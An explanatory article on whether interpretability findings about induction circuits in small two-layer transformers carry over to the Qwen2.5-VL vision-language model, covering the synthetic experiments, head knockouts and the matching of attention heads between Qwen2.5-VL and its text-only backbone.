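# Testing Interpretability Findings from Small Transformers on Large Vision-Language Models such as Qwen2.5-VL

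## Small transformers, Qwen2.5-VL, and what a transfer test compares

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by identifying what its internal components compute, which inputs they use, and how they affect the output. Many of its claims come first from transformers (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) that are far too small to deploy. A researcher trains a model with a few layers on artificial data and works out how it solves its task. The researcher then runs a transfer test, which checks whether a large released model solves a similar task in the same way.

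Large vision-language models (VLMs) are language models that also take images as input. Qwen2.5-VL, which the Qwen team at Alibaba released in early 2025, is a common choice. *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Huang, Roth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether findings about in-context learning (ICL) in small transformers hold in large VLMs. ICL is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to the model's weights.

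### Attention heads and the residual stream

A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers (2,048 of them in the decoder of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL), and every layer computes an update and adds it to that vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Two kinds of component add to it. Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time, while attention heads move information between positions, so heads are the obvious place to look when a task depends on relating one part of a prompt to another.

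For every position *i* a head computes a query vector q_i, and for every position *j* a key k_j and a value v_j. In the decoders at issue, position *i* can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. The attention weights are

a_ij = softmax_j (q_i · k_j / √d)

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one over *j*. The head then adds W_O Σ_j a_ij v_j to the residual stream at position *i*, with W_O a learned matrix. So the weights settle where a head reads from, and the values together with W_O settle what it copies. Since each head's contribution is a separate term in a sum, a researcher can delete that one term and leave the rest of the layer as it was.

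A mechanistic claim names components of a model and the operation they perform, and it predicts what will go wrong when someone interferes with them. "The model learns from examples in its prompt" describes only behaviour. Plenty of evidence is too weak to support a mechanistic claim. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property off a model's internal vectors. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, a review of methods, warns that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, since the model may never use it. Attention maps have a similar weakness, because a head can attend to the right token and contribute almost nothing to the answer.

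### Why researchers start small

Huang and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on points scattered around artificial class centres. They could set the number of classes, how often a class recurred within a sequence, and how unequal the class frequencies were, all of which vary together in a natural corpus. They could also swap one architectural part for another, retrain from scratch with five random seeds, and record the attention patterns throughout training. Only the finished weights of Qwen2.5-VL are public, so nobody outside Alibaba can rerun its training with one statistic changed.

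Control over the training data also lets experimenters distinguish two ways a model can give the right label. In in-weight learning (IWL), training has stored the association between item and label in the weights, so the model doesn't need the examples in the prompt. In ICL, the model takes the association from the prompt. Both give the same answer on an ordinary test item, so Huang and colleagues designed tests that separate them. They measured IWL on training classes that do not appear among the prompt's examples, and ICL on entirely new classes that do. They also tested ICL by permuting the labels of familiar classes in the prompt, so that a memorised answer would be wrong. These tests depend on knowing everything in the model's training data.

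The small model's data, however, are much simpler than real images and text, because each item is a single, already clean vector. Huang and colleagues concede that such data probably understate how hard it is to align real images with text, and they describe the step to large models as "a qualitative bridge rather than a fully verified one".

### The induction circuit on one short sequence

The mechanism under test is the induction circuit, which Huang and colleagues adopt from earlier work on text-only transformers. It needs two attention heads in different layers. Suppose the prompt contains item A with the label "dax", item B with the label "perpo", and then a query A′, which is a new member of A's class.

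| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | item A | dax | item B | perpo | query A′ |
| Copied in by the previous-token head | nothing | A | dax | B | perpo |
| Attention from position 5 in the later layer | low | high | low | low | low |

In the early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information from it. The vector at position 2 then holds the label "dax" and information about the item before it, and the vector at position 4 holds "perpo" and information about B. The head also does this at positions 3 and 5, where the copy isn't useful.

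In the later layer, an induction head forms a query from A′ at position 5 and compares it with the keys at earlier positions. The trace of A at position 2 matches best, so the head attends there, reads out the stored label, and writes it into the residual stream at position 5, from which the model predicts "dax". Item A at position 1 would also resemble A′, but attending there would retrieve a picture and no label, so the first step is needed to place a trace of A at position 2.

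On this account, removing either head should ruin ICL in a model with no other route to the answer. Without the previous-token head, the label positions contain no information about their items, so the induction head has no basis for attending to "dax" over "perpo". Without the induction head, that information is present, but no label reaches the query. A two-layer model plausibly has no other route, but a model with dozens of layers may well have several.

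### Qwen2.5-VL, step by step

An image passes through three components. The first is a vision encoder, itself a transformer, which cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each. It processes images at their original resolution, so a larger image yields more patches. Much of its attention stays within local windows, which keeps the amount of computation proportional to the number of patches (*Counting Circuits*, 2026).

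A two-layer network called the merger then compresses each block of 2 by 2 neighbouring patches into one vector of the length the decoder requires. An image of 448 by 448 pixels gives 1,024 patches and therefore 256 visual tokens.

The third component is the decoder, a language model. According to Singh, He and Linzen (2026) in *A Failure of Imagination*, the visual vectors join the token sequence, and the decoder treats them like the vector of any other token. The decoder has no separate components for images, and the heads that read text also read images, so it makes sense to ask whether a circuit for text could also serve for images.

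The decoder starts as Qwen2.5, the Qwen team's text-only model. According to Singh and colleagues, the team first trained the vision encoder to match images with captions, then trained all three components together on questions about images, with nothing frozen, and finally adapted the model to long videos. The text-only Qwen2.5-3B and the decoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B therefore have different weights but the same layout, so "layer 19, head 11" refers to the same position in both. Singh and colleagues call two models related in this way a minimal pair. They used Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL to test whether visual training helps with shape-counting problems written as drawing code, and found essentially no benefit. This suggests that visual training barely changed how the decoder handles text, at least on that task, but it is little evidence about which heads the model uses once an image is present.

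The 3B model's decoder has 36 layers with 16 query heads each, 576 in all. They are called query heads because groups of them share keys and values to save memory, though each head computes its own attention pattern. Five heads are therefore less than one per cent of the total.

Attention as written above is blind to order, so a transformer needs some code for position. Older designs add a position vector to each token. Qwen2.5 uses rotary position encoding (RoPE), which splits queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If R_m is the rotation for position *m*, then

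(R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_{n−m} k)

and the match between two tokens depends on their contents and on the distance between them, whatever their absolute places. Different pairs of coordinates rotate at different speeds, which lets the model register both short and long distances.

Because a picture has no natural single order, the multimodal form of RoPE in Qwen2.5-VL gives each token three position numbers, for time, height and width, and assigns each number its own share of the coordinate pairs. For text, the three numbers are equal, which makes the scheme the same as ordinary RoPE. Within a still image, the time number stays constant while height and width follow the patch's place in the grid. For video, the time number tracks real time. This affects induction circuits because moving back one token is always the same step in position in text, but within an image it usually means moving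 one patch to the left or, at the start of a row, to the last patch of the row above.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) presents a successor to Qwen2.5-VL with the same three-part design, built on Qwen3 decoders. It comes in four dense sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters and two mixture-of-experts versions of 30 and 235 billion, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Visual information also enters the decoder differently, which matters for repeating a circuit study on the newer model. In Qwen2.5-VL it enters only at the input, with the token vectors. *Counting Circuits* notes that Qwen3-VL also feeds features from several depths of the vision encoder into the decoder's first three layers.

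In this literature, "production-scale" generally means open-weight models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is smaller than the term may suggest. Huang and colleagues use "production" for their Qwen2.5-VL experiments, but all of their work on individual heads concerns the 3B version, and they use the 7B version only in a comparison of accuracy. There are exceptions, such as Singh and colleagues, who ran part of their study on a Qwen2.5 model of 72 billion parameters but lacked the compute to train at that size, so they used a 7-billion-parameter model for the part that required training. Outside researchers cannot do this work on the strongest commercial systems, because the weights are secret and the models' internal states therefore cannot be read or altered.

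### The Open-MI task

A transfer test also needs a behaviour that both models can show. Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales (2024) found in *VL-ICL Bench* that few-shot captioning and question answering are poor candidates. Examples in the prompt raised VLMs' scores a little on these tasks, but the gain nearly vanished once the scoring ignored the format of the answer. The models had mostly learned how answers in the dataset were phrased. Zong and colleagues assembled ten other tasks that require information from the examples.

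Huang and colleagues used Open-MI (Fast Open MiniImageNet) for their work on attention heads. Each prompt involves two categories of photographed object, each with an invented name. The prompt starts with an instruction to induce the concept from the examples and answer in a word or phrase. The examples follow, each consisting of an image, a question and an answer, and the prompt ends with a new image and a question with no answer. For example, a prompt might show a photo of a dog with the question "What is this?" and the answer "dax", then a photo of a bus with the same question and the answer "perpo", and finally a photo of a different dog with only the question, for which the correct answer is "dax".

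The invented names block in-weight learning in a released model, as new classes do in a small one. All sixteen image-to-text models in the main comparison by Zong and colleagues scored zero on this task without examples. When the team used the objects' real names, GPT-4V reached 48 per cent without examples. With examples and invented names, the models' best scores ranged from 28.5 per cent for Otter to 98.7 per cent for the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision.

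Zong and colleagues put the chance rate at effectively zero because the model may write any word. Huang and colleagues use 0.50, which is right for a model that always gives one of the two names in the prompt and picks between them blindly. The difference between these baselines helps diagnose a damaged model. If its accuracy falls to about 0.50, this suggests that it still copies a name from the prompt but can no longer match the query to the right example. A fall well below 0.50 would point to broader damage or to a systematic preference for the wrong name.

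The Open-MI prompt also differs from the five-token sequence above, where each label directly follows its item. In Open-MI, an image occupies many tokens, and the words of the question stand between it and the name. A head that attends one token back from "dax" therefore reaches the end of the question or formatting, not the dog image. For the two-step circuit to work there, an earlier component must already have moved a summary of the image to the token before the name, or other heads must link the name and image over the longer distance.

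### Knockout, patching, and four senses of transfer

Two interventions recur in the evidence. A knockout removes a component's contribution during a forward pass to test whether behaviour depends on it. The simplest version sets the contribution to zero. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* describes replacing it with an average over many inputs as more natural, since a zero may be unlike anything later layers received in training. The related attention knockout blocks attention between chosen tokens and leaves the rest of the head unchanged.

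Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another to test what information the state carries. For example, two Open-MI prompts might be identical except that "dax" and "perpo" are swapped. If copying one head's output from the second run into the first changes the answer from "dax" to "perpo", that output carried the choice of name. Copying a state from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether that state is enough to restore the right answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the intact run needed its original state to get the answer right.

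"The mechanism transfers" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next. The weakest claim is that the behaviour transfers, meaning that the large model learns names from its prompt, as the small one does. The two models could do this with very different internal mechanisms.

Transfer of location is hard to define between a small transformer and Qwen2.5-VL. The second layer of a two-layer model has no counterpart among 36 layers, so a researcher looking for "the same head" in Qwen2.5-VL has to search by function, for heads whose attention has the expected pattern. Layer and head numbers do correspond exactly between Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so a researcher can check whether the same numbered heads stand out in both. This comparison between two large models gives evidence about whether the VLM inherited heads from its backbone, and it uses the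 small model only as a guide to what to look for.

When people say a finding transfers, most probably mean that the heads play the same causal role in both models. Knocking out those heads should then damage ICL in the large model as it does in the small one. The effect need not be the same size, because the large model may have other ways to reach the same answer. A modest drop in performance is therefore compatible with the claim, but removing any handful of heads might also cause one, so these experiments need a comparison with randomly chosen heads.

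The last sense is developmental, and asks whether the circuit forms and later changes in the same order during training. Huang and colleagues could follow this in the small model from its random initial weights. For Qwen2.5-VL, they had only the text-only backbone and the finished VLM, with no checkpoints in between, and any training they added had to start from a model that could already do the task to some extent.

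## The small-model experiment on learning from image-text examples

Huang and colleagues took their small-model task from *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2024), which used a minimal attention-only network to reproduce known links between training data and in-context learning (ICL). The network receives a sequence of labelled items and then labels one more. Huang and colleagues added a second kind of item to each example to represent images, and used a decoder closer to those of current language models.

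### Items, labels and controls

In the one-modality version, a sequence consists of N items, each followed by its label, and then a query item:

x_1, ℓ_1, x_2, ℓ_2, …, x_N, ℓ_N, x_q

In the two-modality version, every example also has an item x′ from the other modality, and so does the query:

x_1, x′_1, ℓ_1, …, x_N, x′_N, ℓ_N, x_q, x′_q

N is 8 by default, so the model reads 17 tokens in the first version and 26 in the second. Except in the tests of IWL, at least one example shares the query's class, so the prompt contains the answer.

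The items contain no words or pixels. Each is a vector from a Gaussian mixture, a set of random clouds of points with one cloud per class. In a modality with D-dimensional vectors, class *k* has a centre μ_k whose coordinates come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/D. A member of the class is

x = (μ_k + ε η) / √(1 + ε²)

where η is fresh noise from the same distribution and ε sets how far the members of a class scatter. Since μ_k and η both have a length of about 1, the division keeps every item at a length of about 1 too. Two members of the same class then have a cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) of about 1/(1 + ε²), which is 0.99 at the default ε of 0.1. Members of different classes have a similarity of 0, give or take about 0.125 in 64 dimensions. By default, then, it is very easy to tell which example matches the query,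 which is rarely true of photographs.

Items in the primary modality have 64 dimensions and 32 possible labels. Items in the secondary modality have 32 dimensions and use only 16 of those labels. Reusing labels mimics a VLM, which answers questions about images in words its text-only backbone already had. The 8,192 classes share 32 labels, so each label covers about 256 classes.

Four controls set the statistics of the training data.

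| Control | What it sets | Effect of raising it with one modality |
|---|---|---|
| K | Number of classes | More ICL, less IWL |
| B (burstiness) | How often each class in a sequence recurs, so that N examples cover N/B classes | More ICL, less IWL |
| ε | Scatter within a class | More ICL, but slower training |
| α | Inequality of class frequencies, with the *k*-th most common class at a frequency proportional to k^−α | Less ICL, more IWL, with the best balance at α = 1 |

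The decoder has two layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that an induction circuit needs at least two layers for the same kind of task. That study used networks with only attention layers, while Huang and colleagues included standard parts of recent language models, such as RoPE, the SiLU activation function and a rescaling step called RMSNorm. They trained every model to convergence and averaged the results over the five seeds.

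### Scoring ICL and IWL, and what guessing would score

Huang and colleagues report ICL accuracy as the average of their two ICL tests, one with new classes and one with permuted labels.

A model that guesses at random among the secondary modality's 16 labels has an accuracy of 0.0625. Guessing only among the labels in the prompt raises this by an amount that depends on B. At B = 1, the eight examples come from eight classes, so guessing among their labels gives about 0.125. At B = 4, the default in the two-modality experiments, the prompt has only two classes, so guessing gives about 0.5. Some of the accuracies below look less impressive, or more puzzling, when compared with these rates.

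### The text-like stage: data, size and position encoding

The experiments with one modality showed that earlier findings from attention-only networks hold in a more modern decoder, as the table above shows. (According to a caption in the appendix, α increases ICL, which contradicts the main text.) Huang and colleagues explain the pattern as a competition between two ways of reducing the training error. Storing each label in the weights works well with few classes but becomes inefficient with thousands, where reading the label from the prompt is the better solution. In *Towards understanding multimodal in-context learning*, an earlier workshop version of the paper, Huang, Roth and colleagues found that not every training sequence has to repeat its classes. Strong ICL also emerged when some sequences drew their items independently, provided that K and B were high.

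On the same data, models with more layers or attention heads did worse and shifted towards memorisation. Huang and colleagues measure data complexity as K·√B and ask how much a model needs for its ICL accuracy to exceed 0.95. In the workshop version, the axis for this requirement runs from about 6,000 to 18,000 for models with two to eight layers, and from about 10,000 to 25,000 for models with 1 to 16 heads. For comparison, a dataset with K = 8,192 classes and B = 4 has a complexity of 16,384. Extra heads raised the requirement faster than extra layers did. Huang and colleagues suggest that each additional head provides another separate space for storing associations between items and labels. This is a plausible interpretation of the trend, but they did not test it separately.

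RoPE also made ICL need more data in these experiments. Huang and colleagues compared it with absolute position encoding, which adds a position vector to each token, and found lower ICL accuracy with RoPE across the data settings they tried. The attention maps were also blurrier with RoPE, showing only faint versions of the previous-token head and induction head that were clear with absolute encoding. ALiBi, a scheme that penalises attention to distant tokens, did about as badly as RoPE, while a combination of absolute encoding and RoPE fell in between. However, all four schemes could reach near-perfect accuracy with high data complexity and eight examples in the prompt, so the paper's closing statement that RoPE "universally suppresses this capability" is too strong.

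The reason for the effect is less certain. Huang and colleagues hypothesise that RoPE's rotations lack the discrete cue for "one position back" that absolute encoding provides. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, give grounds for doubting this. They looked at released models, including Qwen2.5-7B, and found many heads that attend at a fixed distance, some of them exactly one token back. These heads kept the pattern on random prompts. Their queries and keys were nearly identical for all tokens, so content hardly affected where they attended, and the score that position *i* gives position *j* reduced to

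Σ_l A_l cos(θ_l (i − j) + φ_l)

Here θ_l are RoPE's rotation speeds, and the amplitudes A_l and phases φ_l barely change from token to token. When the fast and medium-speed terms all peak at i − j = 1, the result is a previous-token head. So RoPE can produce such heads, and it evidently produces them in Qwen2.5.

The two findings may still be compatible. Cheng and colleagues prove that these heads emerge in a shallow transformer if the token vectors lie on a cone, meaning they share a common direction. They observed this in the released models. The shared direction gives every token nearly the same query and key. The synthetic items of Huang and colleagues scatter around zero with no common direction, which could make a position-only head harder to learn under RoPE. If this conjecture is right, part of the RoPE penalty comes from the synthetic data and shouldn't appear in Qwen2.5.

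### Adding the second modality

In the second stage, Huang and colleagues kept the decoder from the first stage and attached a projector, a small network that maps secondary items into the decoder's input space. They then trained both networks together on the two-modality sequences.

The main result is that the secondary modality needs far less data than the primary one. After a first stage with 8,192 primary classes, 256 secondary classes were enough for near-perfect ICL at B = 4, a data complexity of 512, whereas one-modality models needed thousands. Huang and colleagues conclude that training on the primary modality builds the circuit, and that the secondary modality only has to give the projector a signal clear enough to map onto it.

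Two further results fit this interpretation. Raising ε helped much more in the secondary modality than in the primary one. This may be because the decoder already represents primary items well, while scattered secondary items force the projector to learn a mapping that generalises. The skews of the two modalities also interacted. When the class frequencies in the first stage followed α = 1, which is typical of words in natural language, ICL and IWL were best balanced with α near 1 in the second stage too.

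With one modality, ICL became harder to learn as models grew. Adding the second modality reversed the effect of size, and larger decoders reached an ICL accuracy above 0.95 with less complex secondary data. Huang and colleagues attribute this to extra capacity for fitting the new modality into an existing circuit. Their explanation assumes that the decoder has already learned ICL from the primary modality. If it has, a larger decoder extends ICL to the secondary modality more easily.

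"Primary" and "secondary" refer to the order of training, so Huang and colleagues also trained models on both modalities together from scratch. The asymmetry reversed, with ICL now depending mainly on the number of secondary classes. In the most favourable group of runs, accuracy stayed between 0.56 and 0.59 with 2,048 or 4,096 secondary classes and reached 0.88 to 0.96 with 8,192, while the number of primary classes made little difference. With 16,384 secondary classes, three of four settings scored between 0.87 and 0.89 but one scored only 0.58, so training was not entirely stable. Without the first training stage, the secondary modality needed thousands of classes, whereas 256 had been enough with it.

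Huang and colleagues explain the reversal by the order of tokens within an example. The label comes directly after the secondary item, with the primary item one step further back, so a previous-token head at the label copies the secondary item. A model that starts from random weights would therefore build its circuit on the secondary modality, unless earlier training on the primary modality had already given it one. This explanation makes sense, but the token order stayed the same throughout, and in the default set-up the two modalities also differ in dimensions and number of labels. Retraining with the primary item next to the label would test the explanation directly.

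### The encoder and two checks with real images

With the projector alone, ICL accuracy fell as the secondary items gained dimensions. Huang and colleagues then added an encoder pretrained to classify secondary items. In the workshop version, accuracy was 0.32 with the projector alone. With the encoder, it rose to 0.86 when they trained only the projector and to 1.00 when they also trained the decoder. The added parameters don't explain the gain, because a larger projector, with as many parameters as the encoder would have added, reached only 0.33.

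Huang and colleagues attribute this to better alignment between the modalities. They compared projected secondary items with the centres of the primary classes using Euclidean distance and centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of vectors match in the pattern of similarities among their members.

| Measure | 32 dimensions | 128 dimensions | 256 dimensions | 512 dimensions |
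|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA without encoder | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| CKA with encoder | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Distance without encoder | 0.95 | 1.47 | 1.82 | 2.15 |
| Distance with encoder | 0.91 | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.45 |

For 512 dimensions with the encoder, the main text instead gives a CKA of 0.10 and a distance of 1.95, a large discrepancy in distance. The encoder improves alignment on either set of figures, but a rise in CKA from 0.07 to about 0.1 seems too small to explain the jump in accuracy from a third to nearly 100%. In the workshop version, the effective rank of the secondary features (roughly, the number of directions in which they vary) dropped from 412 to 25 with the encoder. This compression could make classes much easier to tell apart even if the two modalities remained poorly aligned.

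In two checks, Huang and colleagues replaced the synthetic secondary items with real images but kept the primary items synthetic. The effects of K, B, ε and α carried over, and 256 secondary classes were again enough after a first stage with 8,192 primary ones. They also trained a range of encoders on Omniglot, a collection of about 1,600 kinds of handwritten character, and found that an encoder's accuracy at classifying characters strongly predicted the ICL accuracy of the model built on it. The size of the encoder had no clear effect. Better encoders soon stopped helping when the decoder was frozen, but kept helping when it could still adapt.

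The other check used Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs and the source of the images in Open-MI. Huang and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder and trained only a two-layer projector, with 16, 32 or 64 secondary classes. More classes and higher burstiness again raised ICL and lowered IWL, which supports the asymmetry. With 16 classes and B = 4, ICL accuracy was about 0.58, which they call non-trivial. But if the prompts had the usual eight examples, each contained only two classes, and a decoder that copied one of the two labels at random would score about 0.5, so the 0.58 adds little support by itself.

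### Four measures of the circuit

Accuracy alone doesn't show which circuit a model uses, and the blurry attention maps under RoPE make the circuit hard to identify by eye. Huang and colleagues therefore defined four measures and tracked them during training. In these measures, A_m(i → j) is the attention weight from position *i* to position *j* in layer *m*, T is the sequence length, and *q* is the position from which the model predicts the label.

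**Previous-token head strength** is the average attention that tokens pay to the token just before them:

PHStrength_m^(1) = (1 / (T − 1)) Σ_{i=1}^{T−1} A_m(i → i − 1)

A variant, PHStrength^(2), measures attention two positions back. It matters in the two-modality sequences because the primary item is two positions before its label.

**Induction head strength** is the average attention from the query to the labels of examples from its own class, where P is the set of those label positions:

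IndStrength_m = (1 / |P|) Σ_{j∈P} A_m(q → j)

**Target label association** is the total attention from the query to all labels in the prompt, right or wrong, where Y is the set of all label positions:

TLA_m = Σ_{j∈Y} A_m(q → j)

**Context-label accuracy** involves no attention weights. It is the probability that the predicted label ŷ is one of the labels in the prompt, even if it is the wrong one:

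CLA = Pr(ŷ ∈ {ℓ_1, …, ℓ_N})

High CLA together with low ICL accuracy would mean that a model copies from the prompt but picks the wrong example.

The metrics' definitions limit the values they can take. PHStrength averages over all tokens, although the circuit needs the copying step only at the labels. In a 17-token sequence, a head that attended to the previous token only from the eight label positions would score 0.5, even though it did everything the circuit needs. Because attention weights sum to one, the maximum IndStrength depends on burstiness. With four matching examples, the average weight on their labels cannot exceed 0.25. Since the labels in P are also in Y, a rise in IndStrength tends to raise TLA in the same layer by definition.

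Huang and colleagues correlated each measure with ICL accuracy across runs with different data statistics.

| Measure | Correlation, one modality | Correlation, two modalities |
|---|---|---|
| PHStrength^(1), layer 1 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| PHStrength^(2), layer 1 | – | 0.48 |
| IndStrength, layer 1 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| IndStrength, layer 2 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| TLA, layer 1 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| TLA, layer 2 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
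| CLA | 0.65 | 0.02 |

With one modality, the models that became good at ICL had learned to attend to the previous token and to answer with labels from the prompt. With two modalities, layer-2 IndStrength became the strongest correlate and the correlation for CLA disappeared. CLA was already close to its maximum when the second stage began and stayed there, so it couldn't explain differences between runs, and the missing correlation doesn't mean that copying from the prompt had stopped mattering. Previous-token strength was also stable, while induction strength rose along with accuracy. Huang and colleagues call this refinement, meaning that the second stage leaves the copying step as it was and improves the match between the query and the right example.

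They also claim that the model keeps attending one position back and doesn't learn to skip over the secondary item to the primary one. They cite a "negligible" correlation for PHStrength^(2) in layer 1, but their own full table puts it at 0.48, not far below the 0.58 for one position back. The stable previous-token strength is better evidence for the claim, but it doesn't rule out some attention to the primary item.

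Huang and colleagues next trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict a run's ICL accuracy from the measures, and tested it on unseen runs. Layer-1 PHStrength^(1) and layer-2 IndStrength together explained about 90 per cent of the variance in both settings (R² of 0.91 with one modality and 0.90 with two). Adding layer-1 TLA raised R² to 0.96 in both, and all measures together reached 0.97 and 0.98. Each of the first two measures correlates only moderately with accuracy, but they would predict it well together if the circuit needs both heads, because a strong head would then be useless without the other. The R² values may be somewhat inflated if runs that differed only in their random seed appeared in both the training and test sets. They also show only that the measures are associated with accuracy, and testing whether the heads cause it would require intervening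 on them.

### Knocking out heads and blanking out a modality

For the causal test, Huang and colleagues found the layer 1 head with the highest PHStrength^(1) and the layer 2 head with the highest IndStrength in a trained two-modality model. They then set the attention of one head or the other to zero and measured ICL accuracy again.

| Condition | ICL accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.970 |
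| Without the previous-token head | 0.199 |
| Without the induction head | 0.062 |

An accuracy of 0.062 is about one in 16, the rate for guessing among the secondary modality's labels. Without the induction head, the model apparently had no access to the prompt's labels, as the two-step account predicts for a model with no other route to the answer.

The two-step account fits the result for the previous-token head less well. Under that account, removing this head should leave an induction head that still attends to labels but cannot tell which one is right. The model would then score about 0.5 if the test used the default B = 4, but it scored 0.199. Either the induction head needs the copied item to attend to labels at all, or removing the previous-token head disturbed the second layer in some other way. Both heads are clearly necessary, but the previous-token head may do more than supply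 the information for choosing between examples. The published table does not include results for removing any other head, so there is no comparison.

In another intervention, Huang and colleagues replaced all items of one modality with zero vectors to check whether the model used both. It could have relied on just one, because the query has a primary and a secondary item and either identifies the class. (In Open-MI, only the image does.) Without the secondary items, accuracy fell from 0.967 to 0.336, so the model had not been solving the task from the primary items alone. Without the primary items, accuracy fell to 0.063, which is again one in 16.

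Huang and colleagues infer that the primary modality provides the "structural scaffold" and that the circuit remains anchored in its embedding space. This seems hard to reconcile with a head that copies from one position back. Such a head copies the secondary item to each label's position, and the query position also holds a secondary item, so the two should still match when the primary items are zeroed out. Primary items may contribute to the match, for instance through attention two positions back, or zero vectors may disrupt the model simply because they are so unlike its training inputs. The score of 0.336 without secondary items suggests some disruption, because guessing at random among the prompt's labels would score higher under the default settings. Replacing items with ones from the wrong class, instead of zeros, would keep the inputs realistic and better separate these explanations.

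### Two predictions for large models

In a post announcing the paper's acceptance as an ICML spotlight, Huang (2026) wrote that the team had validated its findings on production-scale models such as Qwen2.5-VL. Huang and colleagues are more guarded in the paper, where they present multimodal in-context learning as a subject "in its own right" and deny that they use the small model as a proxy to explain large ones. They still apply two predictions to released vision-language models.

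The first prediction, P1, is that larger decoders have better multimodal ICL. In the small experiments, this held only for decoders that had already learned ICL from the primary modality. Qwen2.5-VL's decoder plausibly has, since it starts as a text model. A higher score for the 7B version than for the 3B version would agree with P1, but it wouldn't favor P1's explanation over others. The two versions differ in more than the number of layers and heads, and under almost any account of these models, the larger one should do better.

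P2 consists of three claims about the previous-token and induction heads. First, the VLM should have inherited them from its text-only backbone, so the same numbered heads should stand out in both models. Second, the heads should have a causal role in ICL, so removing them should make ICL worse. Third, further multimodal training should refine them, with induction strength rising alongside accuracy while previous-token strength stays flat and CLA stays near its maximum.

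The small-model experiment supports these claims unevenly. Inheritance was partly built into the experiment because the second stage started from the first stage's weights. The heads could still have changed, but the previous-token head did not. The knockouts are strong evidence of causality in a two-layer model, but much weaker evidence that a 36-layer model would show a collapse of the same size. The evidence for refinement comes from correlations and training curves. All three claims also depend on training order. A VLM trained on images and text together from the start would be closer to the experiment in which the asymmetry reversed, and it would lack the text-only circuit that P2 assumes it inherits.

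## Finding the same heads in Qwen2.5-VL

P2 begins with the claim that Qwen2.5-VL inherited its induction circuit from its text-only backbone. To test this, Huang and colleagues scored all 576 attention heads in both Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ("Instruct" marks versions tuned to follow instructions). They ranked each model's heads separately and checked whether the top-ranked heads had the same layer and head numbers in both models.

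### Scoring heads in a released model

Huang and colleagues used 16 two-shot Open-MI prompts with images for the VLM. The text-only backbone can't process images, so they wrote 50 text prompts for it that replace each example's image with the object's real name and keep the same chat formatting. For example, the word "dog" replaces a photo of a dog, and the same question and invented name "dax" follow.

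The previous-token score is defined as it was for the small model. The induction score had to be adapted because the labels in a real prompt have no fixed positions. A tokenizer may also split an invented name into several tokens, and split it differently after a space. Huang and colleagues therefore searched each prompt for both encodings of the name. They averaged the attention from the prompt's last token to the matching positions, and ranked heads by their mean score over the prompts.

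It is unclear from this description whether the search in Qwen2.5-VL covered both names in the prompt or only the correct one, though the phrase "encodings of the label" suggests only the correct one. In the small model, induction strength counts only the labels of examples from the query's class. If the search covered both names, the score would be closer to target label association, and a head that attended equally to "dax" and "perpo" could rank high without helping to choose between them.

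### The overlap, and the overlap expected by chance

These are the five strongest previous-token heads in each model, with layers and heads numbered from 0.

| Rank | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | layer 19, head 11 | layer 1, head 1 |
| 2 | layer 19, head 1 | layer 19, head 11 |
| 3 | layer 31, head 9 | layer 28, head 2 |
| 4 | layer 1, head 1 | layer 23, head 15 |
| 5 | layer 2, head 13 | layer 31, head 9 |

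Three heads appear in both columns: layer 19, head 11; layer 31, head 9; and layer 1, head 1. Four of the VLM's top five heads are in the backbone's top ten, and seven of the VLM's top ten are in the backbone's top 20.

Chance would produce almost no overlap. If the backbone's top 20 were a random draw from 576 heads, the expected number of the VLM's top ten among them would be

10 × 20 / 576 ≈ 0.35

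and the probability of seven or more would be about two in a billion. For the top five against a top ten, the expected overlap is 0.09, and four or more would occur about once in four million draws. A random draw from all heads is admittedly too easy a comparison, since some layers may be much likelier than others to contain previous-token heads. But even if all the candidates sat in a quarter of the layers, the expected overlap would rise only to about 1.4 of ten.

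The evidence for induction heads is weaker, which matters because the induction head selects the right label. The main text applies the seven-of-ten figure to "PH and IH heads", meaning previous-token and induction heads, but the appendix gives it only for previous-token heads. The main text could mean seven of ten for each kind, or it could be loosely summarizing the appendix. Huang and colleagues say they released the full top-20 rankings as data files, which should make this easy to check. Until someone does, only that ambiguous sentence supports the claim that the induction heads are inherited, while the claim for previous-token heads is reasonably well supported.

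### Retention of old weights

The VLM's decoder started from a Qwen2.5 text model and was then trained further, so inherited weights are a more plausible explanation for the overlap than chance. If that training had left the attention heads unchanged, and both models had been given the same prompts, all ten of the top ten heads would have matched. The overlap therefore shows that visual training preserved much of an existing ranking, not that a second network trained on images developed the same solution independently.

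Matching head numbers can't show that two models developed the same head independently, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Reordering the heads, along with their weights, doesn't change the function the model computes. Two networks trained from different random starting points might both develop a previous-token head, but it would be head 11 in both only by chance. A match by number suggests instead that the models' weights have a common origin. To look for independent development, researchers would have to compare what the heads do in separately trained models.

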